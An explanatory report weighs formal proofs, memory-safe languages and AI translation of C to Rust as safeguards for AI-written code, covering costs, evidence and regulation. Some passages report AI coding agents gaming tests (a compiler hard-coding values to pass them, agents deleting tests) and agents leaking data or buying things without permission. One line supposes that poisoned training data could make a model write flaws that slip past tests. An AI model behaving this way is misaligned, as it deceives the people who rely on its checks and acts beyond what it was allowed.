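The injection flaws are promising targets for verification because the rule that user input must not become part of a command is the same for every web application. Experts could write the rule once and developers could reuse it, as Anthropic reused fuzz tests for its 123 libraries. Access control is much harder because only the owner of a program can decide who should see what. A model may be able to infer the rule from the surrounding code, but it could also infer the wrong one and prove that the program follows it.

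### Does a proof still make the remaining risks easier to find?

Inc. Russia reports that the testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more defects in the verified code. Will Wilson, who runs Antithesis, also notes that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or mistakes by users. Antithesis sells an alternative to proofs, so Wilson has a commercial interest in stressing their limits, but the lean-zip experiment had a similar result.

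How damaging Wilson's example is depends on where the defects were. If they involved properties that nobody had specified, or were in the underlying software, the proofs were correct but covered too little, as with both flaws in the lean-zip experiment. In a press release, Wilson's company, Antithesis (2026), argues that coding agents will go on trying to cheat, for example by deleting tests, and therefore need an independent check that they can't fake. Supporters of verification agree, and a sound proof checker with a fixed specification is one such check.

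June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped to verify seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may get a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. Proofcraft benefits if customers believe they need human experts, but the measurements support the warning. About a quarter of accepted contracts fail on concrete examples, so the label "verified" is misleading unless somebody has checked the contract.

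Supporters reply that a proof narrows what people have to inspect. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that once a proof rules out mismatches between the code and the specification, an attacker has to exploit a mismatch between the specification and the real world, or a side channel such as timing. The essay describes verification as one layer of defence among several, a claim that is easier to support than a promise of perfect security.

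Writing a specification can be useful in itself. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* argues that the process makes developers name everyone the system trusts and every property it must preserve, which exposes hidden assumptions between components. Specifications can also catch mistakes that tests miss. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* presents real bugs where a formal specification can distinguish the faulty code from the repaired version but the project's own tests can't.

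It is less clear how much reading a proof saves. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. If that means 1% of the Lean code, it is about 65,000 lines, which would take one person more than 200 hours at 300 lines an hour. Reading the original cryptographic code might not take any longer. But someone reviewing a specification doesn't have to imagine every input an attacker might send, as they would with ordinary code. They have to decide whether the specification describes the right behaviour, and the checker handles the inputs.

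## Should proofs or safer languages be required for AI-written code?

The best-known arguments for shipping AI-written code with proofs are predictions, and the people who make them don't ask for a law requiring proofs. In December 2025, the computer scientist Kleppmann argued that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream. He thinks it has been rare because, for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Users also bear much of that cost, so developers have little reason to pay for proofs. AI makes proofs cheaper and more useful, since nobody has to read code that comes with a proof. Kleppmann would choose AI-written code with a proof over hand-written code without one, and suspects that the main obstacle will soon be developers' habits.

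De Moura came closer to a demand in February 2026, when he wrote that developers should "let AI move fast, but make it prove its work". He argues that the slowness of writing code by hand forced programmers to think about design, and that writing specifications would do so again. He also considers tests a weak check on a model, because the model can fit its code to them. His example is a C compiler built by Claude, which he says contains hard-coded values that satisfy its tests but will fail on other programs. Someone who had tampered with a model's training data could make it write code with flaws designed to slip past known tests.

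De Moura is addressing engineers and proposes no regulator or penalty. He expects them to rebuild the most important software first, including cryptography, storage engines such as SQLite, compilers, and the code that reads data from the network. Other developers would then pick verified components as they now pick open-source libraries. He also argues that verified components will work together correctly by construction. This claim is too optimistic, because it holds only if the components' specifications cover everything the combination needs. In the Cryspen library, for example, a correct multiplication still produced a key that attackers could predict.

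No prominent advocate seems to be calling for a general legal requirement for proofs in AI-written code. The closest proposal comes from Erik Meijer, a researcher at Leibniz Labs. His *Return of the Theorem* (2026) argues that an AI agent should not be allowed to act until a solver has proved the action safe. He is responding to agents that leaked data or bought things without permission. His rule covers what agents do, not all the code they write, which makes it much easier to apply. A company can write one policy, such as a spending limit, and check every purchase against it, whereas each new program needs its own specification.

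### Memory-safe languages as a cheaper rule

Requiring a memory-safe language would take much less work than requiring proofs, because the compiler does the checking and nobody has to write a specification. Google's experience with Android is the best evidence that this works. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the US think tank IFP, notes that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share didn't fall only because other flaws became more common.

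By November 2025, Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but even at the top of the plausible range, about 1.1 per million lines, Rust's rate would be about 900 times lower. Some of the gap may exist because people have been looking for flaws in the C and C++ code for much longer.

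Rust programmers can switch off some of the compiler's checks in "unsafe" blocks, which critics of the language often point to. These blocks contain about 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If those lines were as flawed as C++ code, they would hold about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities. Google found one, in the unsafe code of an image decoder called CrabbyAVIF. Google fixed it before release, and Android's memory allocator would have prevented attackers from exploiting it anyway.

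Rust doesn't seem to have slowed Android's developers down. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in review. Developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many engineers wrote code in both languages. But Google didn't assign the languages at random, so Rust may have gone to newer components that were easier to work on.

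The remaining C++ is still dangerous. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that Google's November 2026 update fixed 216 flaws. The worst, a buffer overflow in a C++ file with a 2017 copyright notice, could let attackers take over a phone without its owner touching anything. About 44% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix.

### What Rust would leave in AI-written code

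A memory-safety rule would do less for AI-written code than for Android, because models already write much of their code in memory-safe languages. The US National Security Agency's list of such languages, quoted in TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, includes Python, Java, C# and Go. All four languages in Veracode's test prevent buffer overflows, yet models still failed about 44% of the security tasks. Injection flaws, broken access control, weak cryptography and leaked passwords are just as possible in Rust.

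Sergei G (2026), in *rust-in-peace*, shows which kinds of flaws remain in Rust code in practice. He used AI agents to search popular Rust projects and confirmed 63 flaws by triggering each one. They included crashes, extreme slowdowns on certain inputs, and ordinary logic errors. Some were number-handling mistakes that reached unsafe code, where a wrong length can still corrupt memory. Six were in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

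When Rust stops an attack, it may do so by halting the program. If OpenSSL's heartbeat code had been in safe Rust, reading past the end of the message would have caused an error instead of leaking private keys, but an attacker might have been able to crash the server repeatedly. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) describes how a Rust program tried to use a missing value and halted, causing an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025. Wallach also warns that code for reading complex file formats can be dangerous in any language, because programs base security decisions on what it returns.

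Requiring proofs or safer languages would matter most where models still write C and C++, because most of the flaws Farhad and Dass found in that code were memory errors.

### Translating old C code

Writing new code in Rust leaves the old C in place, and rewriting the C by hand is very expensive. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. He manages TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme aims to translate C automatically into Rust as good as a skilled developer's, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page. Six teams began work in June 2025. One of them, a group of four universities, received $5 million, according to *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025).

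Older tools translate C to Rust mechanically, following the structure of the C so closely that the result is mostly unsafe Rust. Language models write more natural code, but they may change what the program does. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes how Intel's team tries to avoid both problems. Their system gives the model one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that the others depend on. A line at the top of each file makes the compiler reject any unsafe code. The system then connects the new Rust to the remaining C, runs the program's tests on the combined code, and retries if any fail.

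Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations passed every test for 75 of 80 test projects, which ranged from 150 to 3,000 lines, and GPT-5.4's did so for 70. The team also translated 112,000 lines of libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, this time without using its tests. The result compiled with no unsafe code, so the compiler had guaranteed memory safety, but several commands crashed immediately. In one place, the program compared the addresses of two items instead of their contents, and some file operations were empty placeholders. A developer and an AI assistant took eight hours to get a benchmark script running.

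Other teams have had similar success with larger programs. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) translated six interpreters (programs that run code in another language) of 6,000 to 23,000 lines each. Each translation needed a person to step in one to 11 times, and all six passed their tests. Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní* reports that Claude moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The developers kept the new code close to the old so that they could compare the two.

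| Project | Lines translated | Cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate for rewriting C | 1 billion | $1 trillion | $1,000 |
| The Great Refactor (planned) | 100 million | $100 million | $1 |
| Bun | 535,000 | $165,000 | $0.31 |
| libgit2 | 112,000 | About $2,500, plus eight hours of a developer's time | $0.02 |

These costs cover different amounts of work. The libgit2 money paid for a program that could run one benchmark. The Great Refactor's budget would also pay for choosing the libraries, checking the translations and persuading people to use them. IFP wants a new non-profit to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030, mostly with public money. IEEE Spectrum lists securing that money among the project's challenges, along with the shortage of Rust experts.

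Judging by these costs, translation itself is no longer the main expense. It is harder to show that the new program does what the old one did, especially when the old one has few tests and no specification. It isn't even clear what counts as the same behaviour. Wallach shows a C program that crashes if the user forgets to type a name, and a Rust version that prints a greeting with the name left out. Most people would call that an improvement, but another program might rely on the old behaviour.

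When Google's engineers used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, in Rust, they tested the new version by giving it and the original the same inputs and comparing the results. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version was as fast as the original but that the AI's work still needed human oversight. According to ETN's *Tekoäly muuntaa Ubuntun koodin Rustiksi*, Canonical, the company behind the Linux system Ubuntu, will combine such tests with formal checks in a three-year project with the University of Bristol. The project will treat every AI translation as untrusted until it has been shown to match the original, and will start with two of Ubuntu's security components.

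### Would testing and review buy more safety?

Even if proofs work, opponents of requiring them can argue that the money would do more good elsewhere. Most software has no precise specification, and its requirements change so often that any specification would need constant rewriting. Meanwhile, testing and review by AI have become very cheap. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries of up to 3,500 lines. The median cost was $4.20 per library, and the median test suite exercised 91% of the branches. Sergei G says a security check that would have taken real engineering time two years earlier now takes a few dollars and an evening.

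AI-written proofs for Rust cryptography cost a few dollars per line, so proving a 1,000-line library might cost $3,000. That is several hundred times as much as the tests cost, but a proof gives more assurance, because tests can exercise every branch and still miss a flaw like Heartbleed.

No published experiment seems to have directly compared proofs with tests and review. A fair one would spend the same budget on proofs for one copy of a program and on tests and review for another, then have attackers look for flaws in both. For now, IFP's cost estimates allow a rough calculation. IFP assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that an exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, so the average vulnerability costs about $27,000. IFP also expects translating 100 million lines of code to save about $2 billion, which implies roughly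 one vulnerability per 1,000 lines.

The table starts from those figures and assumes that Rust removes the 70% of vulnerabilities that involve memory. It also assumes that AI testing and review catch two-thirds of the rest, though that fraction is a guess.

| Stage | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | Expected cost per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original C or C++ | 1.0 | $27,000 |
| After moving to Rust | 0.3 | $8,100 |
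| After testing and review | 0.1 | $2,700 |

At $3,000 per 1,000 lines, a proof seems well worth its price for the original C code, but after the cheaper measures it costs slightly more than the flaws it could still prevent, even if its specification is perfect and free. So for average code, the opponents are probably right that a proof should come last.

But few programs are average. If attackers exploited 5% of the flaws in a popular library, the remaining ones would cost about $24,000 per 1,000 lines, eight times the price of the proof. In an app that nobody attacks, they would cost $300 at most. If the price of proofs fell to 30 cents a line, they would be worthwhile for average code too, provided that somebody could write the specifications at a similar price.

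De Moura also replies that proofs can replace existing costs. Makers of aircraft and medical devices spend years testing their software for certification, and he thinks verified code could cut this to weeks. This may be the best economic argument for proofs, but it depends on certifiers accepting a proof in place of some tests.

Teams can also combine proofs with safer languages. Runtime Verification says its engineers took a small piece of the Linux kernel that had contained a serious vulnerability, rewrote it in safe Rust, and compared the two versions on the same inputs. They kept both the step that counts how much memory to reserve and the step that fills it, because the flaw was a mismatch between the two. If they had simplified those steps, they would have proved the absence of a bug that could no longer occur.

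### Which code should a rule cover?

A rule for all AI-written code would be very hard to enforce because outsiders often can't tell who wrote a piece of code. Labels are often missing, and detectors make too many mistakes. If labelling code as AI-written meant having to supply a proof, many developers would stop labelling it, and researchers would lose the little information they have. Authorship is also the wrong basis for a rule, since Mao and colleagues found that high-risk alerts were about equally common in AI-written and human code.

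The volume would also be a problem. If a person spent five minutes reading a specification for each of the 110 million pull requests that agents started in September 2026, it would occupy about 57,000 people full time.

A rule for critical systems would be easier to enforce, since regulators usually know who makes aircraft controls or runs a power grid. But the rule would have to name the properties to prove, because a supplier who only had to show that code was "verified" could write a specification that requires almost nothing. It would also have to deal with free libraries, whose volunteer authors may not know that a power company uses their work. It would be fairer to hold the company that sells or runs the critical system responsible for these libraries than their authors.

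A rule that applies to all code avoids the need to determine whether a person or an AI wrote it. Such a rule is realistic for memory safety, but requiring proofs for all code would be prohibitively expensive.

| Rule | How an outsider could check it | Burden on prototypes and small teams |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs for every AI-written change | Only by knowing who wrote each change | Very heavy |
| Proofs of named properties in critical systems | Rerun the proof checker and read the specification | Small, if the system's owner pays |
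| A memory-safe language for new products, whoever wrote them | Compile the code and list the unsafe parts | Small, since many already use one |

The strongest case is for the last rule, with proofs added for small, heavily attacked components. The rule would need some exceptions. Vander Stoep notes that an operating system needs unsafe code to control hardware directly. Prototypes could also be exempt until somebody sells them or uses them to handle other people's data.

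A proof requirement would also be a problem for small teams. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a compiler proof that its author produced with Claude in about four days, comparable to one that had taken several months by hand. But the author finds it disconcerting that such work now depends on commercial models whose price and availability can change at any time. A law requiring proofs would in effect force many small companies to pay for those models.

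### What laws, buyers and companies demand now

None of the main rules in the US or the EU requires developers to prove their code correct. Official US advice on memory safety is voluntary. The cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI urged software makers to use a memory-safe language or, for existing products, to publish a plan for removing memory flaws by 2026, according to TechRepublic. In June 2025, CISA (2025) and the National Security Agency published a guide that encourages organisations to adopt safer languages and discusses the difficulties. One company told Bloomberg that rewriting all its C++ would probably remain "impractical" (*US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages*, 2025).

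The US government could demand more as a customer, and IFP wants federal purchasing guidelines to favour memory-safe software. Policy moved the other way in January 2026, when the White House budget office withdrew a rule that required agencies to obtain a statement from suppliers that they followed secure development practices. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the office's complaint that the rule had imposed "unproven and burdensome" processes that put compliance ahead of real security. The new memo, Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), makes the head of each agency responsible for the software on its network. An agency could still ask its suppliers for Rust or for proofs, but no government-wide rule requires it to.

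The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of digital products, and its main duties begin in December 2027. Hermeling (2026), in *Ada Is a Memory-Safe Language. It's Also Not New. That's the Point*, notes that the act doesn't mention memory safety and relies on broader terms such as "state-of-the-art" and "secure-by-design". Hermeling works for AdaCore, which sells tools for a memory-safe language. The vague wording could make the law stricter over time, because a new product written in C may no longer count as state of the art once most competitors use something safer.

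Liability would address Kleppmann's point that users bear the losses from developers' bugs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People harmed by a defect can claim compensation without showing that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not a business's losses, so it excludes many of the costs of a hack. Makers who face claims can choose the cheapest way to prevent them, whether Rust, testing or proof.

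Insurers could reward the same choices with lower premiums. But to set a fair discount for verified software, they would need a record of claims against it, and such software is still too rare for one to exist.

For now, the strictest rules are those that companies set for themselves, such as Amazon's nightly test of Cedar against its verified model. A Rust team can ban unsafe code in its project with one line, `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which Intel's researchers used. The compiler then rejects unsafe code whether a person or an AI wrote it, but the ban doesn't cover the libraries the project uses.
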